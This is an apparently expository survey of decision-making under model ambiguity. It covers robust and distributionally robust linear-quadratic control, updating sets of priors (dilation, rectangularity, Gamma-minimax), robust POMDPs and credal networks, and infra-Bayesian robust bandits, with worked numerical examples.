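This is the entropic risk from the Kullback-Leibler dual, so in effect nature changes the distribution of the noise and pays $2\lambda$ per unit of divergence. For Gaussian noise with variance 1, shifting the mean by $m$ produces a divergence of $m^2/2$, so nature pays $\lambda m^2$, the same price as in the H-infinity game. The two problems have the same Riccati recursion and the same controller. (QuantEcon's *Robustness*, a lecture with code for such problems, uses one symbol for both prices. Its formulas for random noise are exact if the price of divergence is twice that symbol.)

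With λ = 4 in the scalar example, the worst-case disturbance is still Gaussian, but its variance is 1.78 instead of 1 and its mean is 0.19 times the current state. It therefore tends to push the state away from zero, and more strongly the farther away the state already is. The breakdown occurs at the same value of λ as before. If λ is at most $p$, the exponential of the cost grows at least as fast as the Gaussian probabilities shrink, so its expectation is infinite.

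Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought these methods into economics and reinterpreted them. Their decision maker has one approximating model and fears that the true model is a different one near it. The disturbance stands for whatever the approximating model leaves out. QuantEcon's examples are nonlinear effects, drifting parameters, missing variables and neglected dependence on the past. Economists call preferences that penalize nature for diverging from the approximating model *multiplier preferences*.

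*Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) connects this to the maxmin rule. If divergence from the trusted model is capped at a fixed limit instead of penalized, the problem is an instance of Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, and the ambiguity set contains all the models within the limit. The theory does not specify which priors to include, but here the trusted model and the limit determine the set.

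### A price or a limit

For a given problem, penalizing disturbances and limiting them are interchangeable. Let $V(\lambda)$ be the lowest cost the agent can guarantee when nature faces a penalty λ per unit of disturbance. Under suitable conditions, the lowest cost the agent can guarantee when nature has a total disturbance budget η is the minimum over λ of $V(\lambda) + \lambda\eta$.

But the penalty on divergence that matches a given radius changes with the problem. In the earlier accident example, a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.05 raised the accident probability from 0.1 to 0.207, and the matching penalty was 1.17 per unit of divergence. Suppose the accident now causes a loss of 2 instead of 1. The worst probability in the ball is still 0.207, but if the penalty stays at 1.17, the worst-case probability rises to 0.38 because each deviation now adds more to the expected loss. An agent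 with a fixed penalty therefore becomes more pessimistic as the stakes rise, and no single ambiguity set describes its choices in both cases. Taşkesen and colleagues count this against risk-sensitive control, since the designer cannot specify in advance the set of distributions that the controller guards against.

The penalty version is easier to compute with than the total budget. Hansen and colleagues show that under a total budget, the remaining budget becomes an extra state variable, like the counter in the "lightning does not strike twice" model. In equilibrium, however, it is a function of the ordinary state, so the agent does not need to observe it, and the penalty version omits it.

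A separate limit at each step makes the problem harder to compute. Kim and Yang (2021), in *Distributional Robustness in Minimax Linear Quadratic Control with Wasserstein Distance*, study an agent that observes the state and has samples of past disturbances. Nature may choose a new distribution at every step after seeing the state. If nature is penalized by λ times the squared Wasserstein distance from the samples (with $p = 2$ in the earlier notation), the worst-case distribution moves each sample to a position that is linear in the state, and the H-infinity recursion gives the controller's gain. If the distance is instead limited to a radius θ at each step, the worst-case cost is no longer a quadratic function of the state, and dynamic programming becomes impractical with many state variables.

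Kim and Yang therefore use the penalised controller and prove that its cost under the fixed radius is at most $\lambda\theta^2$ plus the optimal penalised cost. Finding the λ with the lowest bound is a convex problem in one variable. In the scalar example with noise of variance 1 and θ = 0.5, the bound on the average cost is lowest, at 3.86, when λ is about 5.5.

### Uncertain noise with imperfect measurements

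If the noise must have mean zero and be independent over time, nature cannot react to the state. In the same example, nature can then only raise the noise's standard deviation from 1 to 1.5, and the ordinary controller is optimal, with a worst-case cost of 1.618 × 1.5² = 3.64. The problem is harder when the agent's measurements are also noisy, because the agent must then decide how far to trust them.

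Taşkesen and colleagues studied this case in 2023. Each noise term has its own Wasserstein ball around a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and all the terms must be independent. The independence requirement makes the ambiguity set non-convex, because a mixture of two distributions in the set can lie outside it. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether two noise terms both have a small variance or both have a large one. The terms are independent given the result of the toss, but not overall, because a large value of one makes a large value of the other more likely. Since the set is non-convex, the standard minimax theorem does not apply.

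They prove that the problem still has a saddle point. The best controller is linear in the measurements, and the worst distribution is Gaussian, even though the set contains many non-Gaussian distributions.

A one-step example shows how the proof works. The task is to estimate a Gaussian quantity $x$ with mean zero and variance 1 from a measurement $y = x + v$. The nominal noise $v$ also has variance 1, but its true distribution may differ from the nominal one by a Wasserstein distance of up to 0.5, so its standard deviation is at most 1.5. The best estimate for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 is $0.31y$.

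- This estimate has a mean squared error of at most 0.69 under every distribution in the set, because the error of a linear estimate depends only on the variance of the noise.
- If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.5, no estimate of any kind has an error below 0.69.

The lowest worst-case error the agent can guarantee is therefore 0.69. The ordinary estimate, $0.5y$, has a worst-case error of 0.81. If the nominal noise is correct, the robust estimate has an error of 0.57, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary estimate.

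The proof for the full problem is also harder because the controls affect later measurements, which affect later controls. Taşkesen and colleagues remove this loop by subtracting from each measurement what it would have been without any noise, which leaves a remainder that does not depend on the controls. They then bound the optimal cost from above by allowing only linear controllers and keeping only the limits on the noise covariances, and from below by allowing only Gaussian noise. The two bounds are the values of the same finite game with the order of moves reversed. The set of possible covariances is convex even though the set of distributions is not, so the minimax theorem applies to this game and the bounds are equal.

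The algorithm finds the worst covariances with the *Frank-Wolfe method*. It starts with some covariances and solves the ordinary LQG problem for them. It then computes how the optimal cost would change with each covariance, finds the permitted covariances that would raise the cost most if that rate of change stayed constant, and moves part of the way towards them. The search for these covariances splits into small separate problems, one for each noise term and one for the initial state. The number of rounds needed to get within ε of the optimum is at most proportional to 1/ε.

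In tests with ten state variables, ten controls and ten measurements, this method was faster than a commercial solver for semidefinite programmes at every planning horizon. With a horizon of ten steps, it reached a highly accurate solution in about 50 rounds.

The 2025 paper extends the theorem to Kullback-Leibler balls, to sets that depend only on means and covariances, and to noise whose mean may differ from zero. Under mild conditions, a nonzero mean does not make the worst case any worse, because the controller can cancel a predictable push. The allowed deviation does more harm when it increases the variance, and no direction has less variance in the worst case than in the nominal model. Taşkesen and colleagues conclude that an engineer who doubts the noise model can increase the noise covariances and design an ordinary LQG controller.

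They also extend the result to the long-run average cost over an infinite horizon. If the system and the nominal noise do not change over time, a fixed linear controller is optimal and the worst noise has the same Gaussian distribution at every step, even though both the controller and the noise distribution may change between steps. *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Gaussian Regulator with Stationary Distributions* (2024) proves a similar theorem for a finite horizon when nature must use the same distribution at every step, even though this constraint links the steps as an unstructured set links the states of an MDP.

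None of this removes the fragility that Doyle found, because the robust controller is still an LQG controller, designed for a noisier system. In Doyle's example with $q = \sigma = 1$, designing for four times as much disturbance lowers the tolerable excess in control strength from 5.6% to 4.9%. Making a controller more robust to the noise distribution can therefore make it less robust to errors in $A$ and $B$.

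### Noise that is correlated over time

Independence is a strong assumption, since gusts of wind or errors in a demand forecast often persist. *The Distributionally Robust Infinite-Horizon LQR* (Hajar, Kargin and colleagues, 2024) allows any correlation between disturbances, within a Wasserstein ball whose squared radius grows in proportion to the number of steps. With a radius of zero and uncorrelated nominal noise, the solution is the ordinary linear-quadratic controller. As the radius grows without limit, the solution approaches the H-infinity controller.

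Between these extremes, the optimal controller is still linear, but no finite number of internal variables can exactly summarise the past disturbances it needs. Hajar and colleagues use an iteration to compute it as a function of frequency, to any desired accuracy, then find the closest controller with a chosen number of internal variables. This avoids earlier methods' semidefinite programmes, which grow with the horizon. They prove that the iteration converges for systems with one state variable, one control and one disturbance.

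### What the guarantee costs

A robust controller does worse than one designed for the true noise distribution, which the designer doesn't know. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) bounds the difference for an agent that has $N$ recorded noise sequences and uses a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around them. Both controllers are linear, so their costs depend only on the covariance of the noise.

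Suppose the ball contains the true distribution. The robust controller's true cost is then no higher than its worst-case cost, which is no higher than the worst-case cost of the ideal controller. Because every covariance in the ball is close to the true one, the ideal controller's worst-case cost cannot be far above its true cost. This gives

$$\frac{\text{robust cost} - \text{ideal cost}}{\text{ideal cost}} \;\le\; \frac{2\rho\,(2\beta+\rho)}{s^2},$$

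where β is the largest standard deviation of the recorded noise in any direction and $s$ is the smallest standard deviation of the true noise. The bound is nearly linear for small ρ and at most quadratic for large ρ. If β and $s$ are both 1, it is 4% for ρ = 0.01, 42% for ρ = 0.1 and 600% for ρ = 1.

A lot of data is needed before a small ball contains the true distribution. To keep the excess cost below a small fraction ε, the theorem requires a number of samples that grows like $1/\varepsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of noise variables over the whole horizon. In the experiment, a system with two state variables and a horizon of five steps has $d = 14$, so halving ε multiplies the required data by about 16,000.

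The experiment suggests that this requirement is far too strict. Martin and Belgioioso used between 50 and 50,000 samples, which is too few for the theorem to apply. They also used Gaussian noise, whose tails are slightly too heavy for the theorem's assumptions. The bound still held, often even when the true distribution was outside the ball, and for radii above about 0.01 it closely matched the growth of the excess cost. With 50 or 100 samples, a small positive radius lowered the true cost because it kept the controller from overfitting the data. With many samples, every increase in the radius raised the cost. At large radii, all the controllers had about the same excess cost, however much data they used.

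### Uncertainty in the system itself

Taşkesen and colleagues left the case of uncertain system matrices $A$ and $B$ open in 2023. For a fixed linear controller, the expected cost is linear in the noise covariances, just as the return in an MDP is linear in the rewards. Errors in $A$ and $B$ instead multiply along the path, as transition probabilities do. For example, without control or noise, the state after $t$ steps is $A^t x_0$, so an error in $A$ enters $t$ times.

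If the agent knows only that the total error is small, the H-infinity method gives a workable test, as in the scalar example. Engineers usually know more than this. One number may describe the strength of a motor, another the delay of a sensor, and the errors in the two have nothing to do with each other. John Doyle introduced the *structured singular value*, μ, in 1982 to use such knowledge. Collect the unknown errors in a matrix Δ that is zero except in blocks along its diagonal, and let $M$ describe how the rest of the system responds to them at a given frequency. Then

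$$\mu(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\|\Delta\| : \det(I - M\Delta) = 0\}},$$

where Δ ranges over matrices with the given structure. If the system is stable without errors, it remains stable for all errors smaller than $1/\mu$, where μ is the largest value over all frequencies.

Suppose the first error affects the second with strength 10, the second affects the first with strength 0.1, and neither affects itself. The determinant is $1 - \delta_1\delta_2$, so at least one error must reach size 1 to cause instability, and μ = 1. If Δ could be any matrix, a single off-diagonal entry of 0.1 would be enough. Ignoring the structure makes the system look ten times as fragile as it is. Replacing an ambiguity set with a rectangular one can similarly make a policy look worse.

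Computing μ exactly is NP-hard in general. Richard Braatz, Peter Young, John Doyle and Manfred Morari proved this in 1994 for problems with real-valued errors, such as an unknown mass or resistance. They used a reduction from maximising a quadratic function over a box, which also makes finding the worst case over a cube hard in one-stage problems.

In practice, engineers compute an upper and a lower bound on μ. The largest singular value of $M$ is never below μ, so it serves as an upper bound. Changing the units of the signals entering and leaving each block alters this value but not μ, and finding the units that make it smallest is a convex problem. In the example, the right units turn the strengths 10 and 0.1 into 1 and 1, so the bound is exact. For the lower bound, engineers search for a set of errors that makes the system unstable. If the errors they expect are smaller than the reciprocal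 of the upper bound, the system is stable. If the search finds a destabilising set within the expected range, the design is unsafe. If neither happens, they can divide the range of errors into smaller pieces and compute bounds for each, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters.

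## Updating a set of priors and acting on hidden states

A Kalman filter updates a single estimate because the agent can plan against one worst-case noise distribution. In most other problems, an agent with a set of priors has to decide how to update the whole set on new evidence. Several rules for doing this are reasonable, but each can behave strangely.

### Keeping every prior or only the good predictors

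The *generalised Bayes rule* updates each prior separately and keeps them all. After the agent observes $B$, the lowest probability of an event $A$ is

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} \frac{P(A\cap B)}{P(B)},$$

and the highest is the maximum of the same ratio. This is the most common rule, but Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, show that it cannot learn from data, however strong, if the agent starts with no prior information.

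For example, suppose that for every $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, the set contains a prior that assigns probability 1 to a coin's chance of heads being $q$. Evidence cannot change these priors, so after 100 heads in a row, the probability of heads on the next toss still ranges from almost 0 to almost 1. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) discusses this problem under the name *belief inertia*. An agent that updates in this way can learn only if its set leaves out priors that evidence barely changes.

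The agent can instead discard priors that predicted the data badly. *Maximum-likelihood updating* keeps only the priors that gave the data the highest probability. This is drastic when there is little data. If the possible values of $q$ run from 0.1 to 0.9, a single head eliminates everything except 0.9. A milder version keeps each prior that gave the data at least, say, a tenth of the highest probability. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, it keeps values of $q$ from about 0.37 to 0.93, and after 70 in 100, from 0.60 to 0.79. The cut-off of a tenth is arbitrary, and the rule will sometimes discard the right prior.

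### Dilation

Let X be a fair coin and Y an independent coin that lands heads with an unknown probability $q$, anywhere from 0 to 1. Somebody tosses both and tells the agent only whether they match. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(X=\text{heads}\mid\text{match}) = \frac{\frac12 q}{\frac12 q+\frac12(1-q)} = q, \qquad P(X=\text{heads}\mid\text{mismatch}) = 1-q.$$

Before the news, every prior gives heads on X a probability of 1/2. Afterwards, the probabilities across the set range from 0 to 1, whatever the news was. This is called *dilation*. For each prior, the two possible updated probabilities, $q$ and $1-q$, average to the original 1/2, but the set is certain to become less precise.

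There is a good case that dilation is not a mistake. Once the agent knows that the coins match, "X landed heads" and "Y landed heads" are the same event, and the agent never knew how likely the second was. In Gong and Meng's example of a clinical trial, a coin toss decides which of two patients gets which of two treatments. Before the toss, by symmetry, each patient has a probability of 1/2 of improving more than the other. After the toss, that probability depends on which treatment is better, which nobody knows.

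Discarding bad predictors does not prevent dilation in the coin example, because every value of $q$ gives a match the same probability, 1/2. It does matter if the agent also does not know whether X and Y are independent. In an example that Gong and Meng take from Andrew Gelman, X is a fair coin, Y is the result of a fight between a boxer and a wrestler, and a witness reports that heads came up if and only if the boxer won. Under the generalised Bayes rule, the boxer's chance of having won can still be anything from 0 to 1. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the priors under which the coin and the fight were certain to agree, so the boxer's chance becomes exactly 1/2, even though the agent knew nothing about the fight beforehand and has learned only that its result matched a fair coin toss.

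*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) studies updating rules that make a set more precise, partly because of dilation. With finitely many possible observations, the generalised Bayes rule cannot guarantee that both ends of an event's probability interval will move inwards. Under the prior that gives the event its highest probability, that probability is an average of its possible updated values, so at least one observation leaves it at least as high as before.

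### Abandoning a plan

Dilation can make a maxmin agent predictably change its mind. Suppose that after learning whether the coins match, the agent can either take 4 or bet on X, which pays 10 for heads and nothing for tails. Before learning this, it compares four plans.

| Plan | Expected payoff | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always bet | 5 | 5 |
| Always take 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bet only after a match | 2 + 5q | 2 |
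| Bet only after a mismatch | 7 − 5q | 2 |

The agent plans to bet whether the news is a match or a mismatch. But if it updates every prior after the news and applies the maxmin rule again, the bet is worth 0 in the worst case and the agent takes 4 instead. This happens in both cases, so the agent is certain to abandon a plan that guaranteed it 5. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 1 not to hear the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected to this refusal of free information.

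The bet's worst prior is $q=0$ after a match and $q=1$ after a mismatch. Since $q$ cannot take both values at once, a plan made in advance benefits, because low values of $q$ that hurt after a match help after a mismatch. An agent that reconsiders after seeing the result no longer counts what would have happened under the other result.

One remedy is for the agent to commit to its original plan. Infra-Bayesian learning has a similar effect because it keeps in its calculations the reward the agent would have received after observations that did not occur.

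### Epstein and Schneider's remedy

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider characterised the sets for which updating every prior never leads a maxmin agent to abandon its plan. A set of priors is *rectangular* if the agent can take the probabilities of the observations from any member, combine them with the updated beliefs of possibly different members after each observation, and always get another member of the set. The worst case then splits into stages:

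$$\min_{P} E_P[u] = \min_{\mu} E_\mu\Big[\min_{P_y} E_{P_y}[u]\Big],$$

where μ gives the probabilities of the observations $y$ and $P_y$ is an updated belief after $y$. The agent can work backwards from the last stage, as it can with rectangular kernels in a robust MDP.

As with kernels, one can enlarge any non-rectangular set until it is rectangular. In the coin example, the smallest such enlargement keeps the probability of a match at 1/2 but lets the probability of heads on X take any value after a match and, independently, any value after a mismatch. Both can be 0, so the enlarged set contains a prior under which X is certain to land tails. The agent must therefore value the bet at 0 even before the news, although it knows that X is fair. It takes 4 from the start and sticks to its plan, but gives up an available guarantee of 5.

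The enlargement also depends on what the agent expects to learn. If it won't learn whether the coins match, it has no reason to enlarge the set, and the bet keeps its value of 5. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, warns that statisticians sometimes call a set rectangular without specifying the order in which information arrives. A set built from priors on a parameter and a fixed model of the data is rectangular if the agent learns the parameter first and the data second. In practice, the data come first. If every observation is possible under every parameter value, only a set containing a single prior can be rectangular for both orders.

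### What nature gains when the agent decides after seeing the data

Statisticians face the same choice under different names. Under *ex ante Γ-minimax*, the statistician chooses a complete rule for responding to data that minimizes the worst-case expected loss over the set of priors. Under *conditional Γ-minimax*, the statistician observes the data, updates every prior, and then picks the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Lim shows that if all the priors assign the same probability to each observation, the conditional method is the same as the ex ante method applied to the rectangular enlargement. The conditional method lets Nature choose a different prior for each observation, instead of a single prior for all possible data as under the ex ante method.

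In Lim's example, an official must approve or reject a policy based on a study of another population. The effect in that population is −2 or 2 with equal probability, and the effect at home differs from it by at most 1. The data indicate the correct sign with probability $p$. The official also believes that the average effect at home is zero, so the effect at home averages $t$ when the study effect is positive and $-t$ when it is negative, for some $t$ between 1 and 3. The loss from approving is minus the effect at home, and the loss from rejecting is zero.

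Consider the rule "approve whatever the data show". Its expected loss is 0 under every prior in the set. Now let $p = 0.9$ and evaluate the rule separately after each observation. After bad data, the expected effect is $-0.8t$ and nature picks $t=3$, for a loss of 2.4. After good data, the expected effect is $0.8t$ and nature picks $t=1$, for a loss of −0.8. The average is 0.8, so always approving now looks worse than always rejecting. In general the average is $2p-1$, which grows as the data become more accurate. (An official who is free to respond to the data approves after good data and rejects after bad data under either criterion, so here the conflict concerns only the comparison of fixed rules.)

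Lim separates two powers that nature gains:

- It can make the effect at home depend on the data in a way that no data could reveal. Lim accepts this as genuine caution.
- It can reach priors that the agent had ruled out. In the example, nature's choices for $p = 0.9$ amount to a prior with an average effect of −0.8 at home, although the official believes the average is zero.

When the possible parameter values are grouped so that the data cannot distinguish values within a group, Nature does not gain the second power if the set of priors fixes the probability of each group and lets the distribution within each group vary independently of the others. Lim proves that the conditional method preserves the original set exactly when these conditions hold. The official's set would meet them without the belief that the average effect is zero, which links the two groups. The coin example fails for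 the same reason, since the probability of heads on X is $q$ in the group of matches and $1-q$ in the group of mismatches.

A set with a separate Kullback-Leibler ball for each group qualifies, but a single ball around the whole prior generally does not. Lim also proves that, for sets that qualify, more informative data never lower the value of a conditional Γ-minimax decision, so the agent never gains by avoiding information. Lim concludes that statisticians should use the conditional method only with such sets. The method is usually easier to compute because the agent needs only one action for the data it has seen, instead of a rule for all the data it might have seen.

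### Beliefs about a hidden state

In planning problems, the agent often cannot see the state. A *partially observable MDP*, or POMDP, adds to an MDP a set of observations and the probability $O(z\mid s')$ of observing $z$ in state $s'$. With a known kernel, the agent can summarise its whole history in a *belief* $b$, a probability distribution over the current state. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the new belief is

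$$b'(s') \;\propto\; O(z\mid s')\sum_s b(s)\,P(s,a,s').$$

The belief then serves as the state of an ordinary MDP with infinitely many states.

In a *robust POMDP*, each possible kernel leads to a different belief. Suppose the owner of the factory machine cannot see whether it is broken, but an alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.1 if it is not. Running a working machine hard breaks it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The probability that the machine is broken after such a run is then between 0.69 and 0.97 if the alarm sounds, and between 0.03 and 0.31 if it does not. The owner has to carry this whole set of beliefs forward. If the breakdown probability never changes, the owner must also remember which value produced each belief. For example, a belief of 0.31 came from a breakdown probability of 0.8, so the owner must use 0.8 again when updating that belief after the next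 run.

### When nature chooses, and what it sees

For rectangular robust MDPs with compact convex sets, it makes no difference whether nature fixes its choice once or chooses again at every visit. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) shows that this equivalence fails when the state is hidden, even if the set is sa-rectangular.

In their example, the agent receives signal 1 or signal 2 with equal probability. After signal 2, the process is in state M. After signal 1, it is in state L with probability 0.9 and in M with probability 0.1, and the agent cannot tell which. The agent then chooses between two actions.

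| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| State L | 200 with probability p | 100 with probability 1 − p |
| State M | 100 with probability 1 − q | 200 with probability q |

Nature chooses $p$ and $q$ independently, each between 0.1 and 0.9, before it sees the agent's action. If nature must fix both values once and for all, the agent can guarantee 66⅔. After signal 1, the agent takes action a with probability 1/3, which makes $p$ irrelevant and earns 63⅓ + 10q. After signal 2, it takes action a with probability 0.7 and earns 70 − 10q. The two effects of $q$ cancel, so nature cannot use $q$ to lower the agent's overall payoff.

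If nature can choose again after seeing the signal, it can use a low $q$ after signal 1 and a high one after signal 2. The agent's best response is to take action a with probability 2/3 after signal 2, which makes $q$ irrelevant there, and to accept the loss after signal 1. This guarantees 65½. As in the coin example, the agent loses its hedge because nature can choose a different worst-case prior after each observation. If nature could not see the signal, it would have to use the same $q$ in both cases, and the guarantee would return to 66⅔.

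The loss is small here, but as with the lever machine, it can be much larger if nature also sees the agent's action before choosing. In another of Bovy and colleagues' examples, letting nature see the action cuts the guarantee from 150 to 30.

Bovy and colleagues also allow cases between a fixed choice and one that nature can always change. For example, a city may try different positions for its drone detectors and then leave them in place, so a delivery drone's probability of being detected becomes fixed only after a while. In a larger version of the example with two signals, the guarantee is 74.0 if all probabilities are fixed from the start, 71.9 if each becomes fixed when it may first have affected the process, and 70.8 if none ever becomes fixed.

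Bovy and colleagues turn every such problem into a game in which each player has its own observations. They use this game to prove that when the number of steps is finite, the agent always has an optimal policy and the order of the maximum and minimum does not matter. It is not known whether this also holds for discounted problems without a time limit. They also find that published algorithms solve different problems that share a name. Four of the six methods they classify let nature choose again each time it sees the agent's action, and the other two make it choose once, in advance.

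### Weighing the worst case against the best

One of those four methods is not purely pessimistic. Saghafian (2018), in *Ambiguous partially observable Markov decision processes*, gives a weight α to the worst model and 1 − α to the best:

$$V_t(b) = \max_a\Big\{ r(b,a) + \gamma\Big[\alpha \min_m h_m(b,a) + (1-\alpha)\max_m h_m(b,a)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $r(b,a)$ is the expected immediate reward, and $h_m(b,a)$ is the expected value of the next belief if model $m$ is correct. Setting α = 1 gives the maxmin rule. In the earlier choice between a sure 4 and an action worth between 3 and 8, this agent takes the sure 4 only if α is above 0.8.

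Saghafian describes a problem with a single fixed but unknown model. But the equation uses the worst and best models anew at every step, so it solves the version in which the model can change between steps. It also treats $b$ as one known belief, although different models lead to different beliefs after the same observation.

In an ordinary POMDP with a finite number of steps, the value is a convex function of the belief, made of finitely many linear pieces, and standard algorithms rely on this. This property can fail when there are several models, because the minimum of several convex functions need not be convex. Saghafian shows that it still holds if, for each action, one model produces less informative observations than all the others. That model is then the worst one whatever the agent believes.

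The amount this agent can lose compared with one that knows the true model is bounded. Suppose there are three states and three observations, γ = 0.9, and rewards are between 0 and 1. For an unlimited horizon, the bound is about 51,000ε, where ε is the largest disagreement between models about the joint probability of any next state and observation. No policy can earn more than 10 in total, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0002.

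The numerical results are more encouraging. In an example with three models and 231 starting beliefs, Saghafian averaged the loss over the beliefs and over which model was true. Values of α between 0.6 and 0.9 gave a lower average loss than either extreme, and 0.7 gave the lowest. But an average over equally likely models is a Bayesian standard, which the maxmin rule is not designed to meet. An agent with α below 1 also gives up the worst-case guarantee, which is the main reason for using the maxmin rule.

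### The cost of computing plans and beliefs

Planning with hidden states is hard even when the agent knows all the probabilities. A plan for several steps must specify an action for every possible sequence of observations. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 8 plans for two steps, 128 for three and more than two billion for five. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning for a limited number of steps in a POMDP is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Those problems include everything in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a goal with a given probability when there is no time limit or discounting.

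A robust POMDP is at least as hard to solve as an ordinary POMDP, which is the special case where the set contains one kernel. If the kernel comes from a finite list and stays fixed throughout, the agent can find its best policy with a linear programme, much as in a one-stage problem. But the programme needs variables for every history, and with two actions and two observations there are about a trillion histories after 20 steps.

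Computing what the agent should believe is a separate problem. A *Bayesian network* describes many variables by giving the probabilities of each one for every combination of values of a few others, its parents. A *credal network* replaces each of these distributions with a set of distributions. The coin example is a small credal network in which X and Y are the parents of a third variable that records whether they match. The task is to find the lowest and highest probability that one variable takes a given value, given the observed values of others. These bounds occur at corners of the sets, but 30 sets with two corners each give about a billion combinations.

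As in planning, the difficulty depends on how nature may choose distributions. Under *strong independence*, nature picks one distribution from each local set. Under *epistemic irrelevance*, its pick for a variable may also depend on variables declared irrelevant to it in the network, so the overall set is larger.

| Network | Nature's choice | Computing exact bounds |
|---|---|---|
| No loops, every variable has two values | strong independence | polynomial time |
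| Tree, one variable has three values and the rest have two | strong independence | NP-hard |
| Tree, any number of values | epistemic irrelevance | polynomial time |

Denis Mauá, Cassio de Campos and coauthors proved the hardness result in the second row in 2014. All these networks are easy with a single known distribution, so the difficulty comes from the sets. The larger set in the third row is easier to handle than the smaller one in the second because the worst-case choices can be made separately for each branch of the tree. Under strong independence, polynomial-time methods can approximate the bounds to within any chosen error if the network is close enough to a tree and each variable has few values.

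Mauá and coauthors also showed that the two assumptions give the same bounds on the next state of a *hidden Markov model*, which is a POMDP without actions. An agent that only watches a hidden process can therefore compute exact bounds on the process's next state in polynomial time.

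## Learning by trial when no model in the set is exactly right

Bayesian updating can find the true model only if the agent gave that model some weight at the start. Realistic environments are usually too complex for any of the agent's models to match exactly. An agent can instead use hypotheses that each describe only the predictable part of the environment, and plan for the worst case over the rest. Agents can learn well this way, but the known efficient algorithms cover only a narrow class of problems.

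### When the true model is missing

An agent considers only two models of a coin, with a chance of heads of 20% or 90%, and starts with equal weights on them. The true chance is 60%. After 200 tosses with 120 heads, the odds favour the 90% model by more than a million to one, and more data make the agent more confident in it. The agent will therefore pay 0.80 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads, although the ticket is worth only 0.60 on average.

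For a coin, the agent can add more models, but this does not work for the physical world. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact Markov description of the world would need an astronomically large state space, and that the world's computational complexity far exceeds the agent's.

Agents that learn about each other also face what *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) calls the grain of truth problem. Two players each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class, but a strategy that does well against everything in that class may lie outside it. At least one player may then face an opponent that its hypotheses do not cover.

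### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 for such cases. In their theory, a hypothesis assigns each action a convex set of outcome distributions instead of a single one. The true distribution may be any member of the set, and may differ each time. The agent starts with a list of possible ambiguity sets and must learn which one applies, whereas in the robust planning problems discussed earlier it knew the set from the start.

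For example, the owner of a food truck can rent it out for 60 a day or sell from it. Selling attracts an average of θ customers a day, where θ is fixed but unknown and at most 100. Each customer buys either an ice cream, which earns 1, or a soup, which earns 2. The split between the two depends on the weather, fashion and perhaps the owner's past behaviour, and the owner has no model of it. Each value of θ is therefore a hypothesis represented by the set of all distributions with an average of θ customers. Selling guarantees an average of θ a day, because in the worst case every customer buys ice cream. The best guarantee is the larger of θ and 60.

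Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies repeated choices of this kind. In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, an agent picks one of several actions, called arms, in every round, and its choice does not change the situation in later rounds. In an *imprecise bandit*, later renamed a *robust bandit*, the true hypothesis $h^*$ gives each arm $x$ a set $h^*(x)$ of possible outcome distributions. The agent's regret after $T$ rounds is

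$$R_T = T\,V^* - E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big], \qquad V^* = \max_x \min_{P\in h^*(x)} E_P[r].$$

The benchmark $V^*$ is the reward that an agent could guarantee in each round if it knew $h^*$ but not nature's choices.

This benchmark is low. Suppose θ is 40 and every customer wants soup. Selling earns 80 a day, but an owner who has learned only that θ is 40 rents out the truck for 60 and has no regret by this benchmark. The owner can do better with a richer list of hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy note that an environment may satisfy several hypotheses at once, and an agent with low regret under all of them earns about as much as the highest of their guarantees. If the list also includes "40 customers on average, all of whom want soup", the benchmark rises to 80.

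A more demanding benchmark is the best fixed action in hindsight, which is standard for *adversarial bandits*, where the rewards can change arbitrarily. With a short list of arms, existing algorithms meet this benchmark and also have low regret in a robust bandit. With infinitely many arms, these algorithms meet it only if the reward in each round depends on the arm in some regular way. In Kosoy's example, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. A small change in timing may make drivers switch routes abruptly, so the reward may not be regular. The robust bandit requires regularity only in the set of possible outcomes, such as a fixed average number of trips.

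### Kosoy's algorithm

The algorithm, called IUCB, extends a family of methods that rely on optimism. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that still fits the data. If that hypothesis is right, the agent does well, and if it is wrong, the agent soon finds out. Here "favourable" refers to the hypothesis with the best worst case. IUCB begins with all hypotheses and repeats four steps:

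1. Among the remaining hypotheses, find the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and select the arm that achieves it.
2. Play that arm repeatedly and keep the average of the outcomes.
3. Stop when this average clearly conflicts with some remaining hypothesis. To measure the conflict, the algorithm represents each hypothesis as a vector and computes its distance from the nearest vector that would fit the average exactly. With hypotheses in $D_Z$ dimensions, it stops after τ rounds if the largest distance is at least $2(D_Z+1)\eta/\sqrt{\tau}$, where η allows for noise.
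4. Discard every hypothesis at a distance of more than $\eta/\sqrt{\tau}$.

The food truck owner starts by assuming θ = 100 and goes out to sell. If about 100 customers come a day on average, the owner earns at least about 100, which matches the best available guarantee. If only 40 come, the owner eventually discards every θ well above 40 and rents out the truck. The owner never tries to predict how the customers will split between ice cream and soup.

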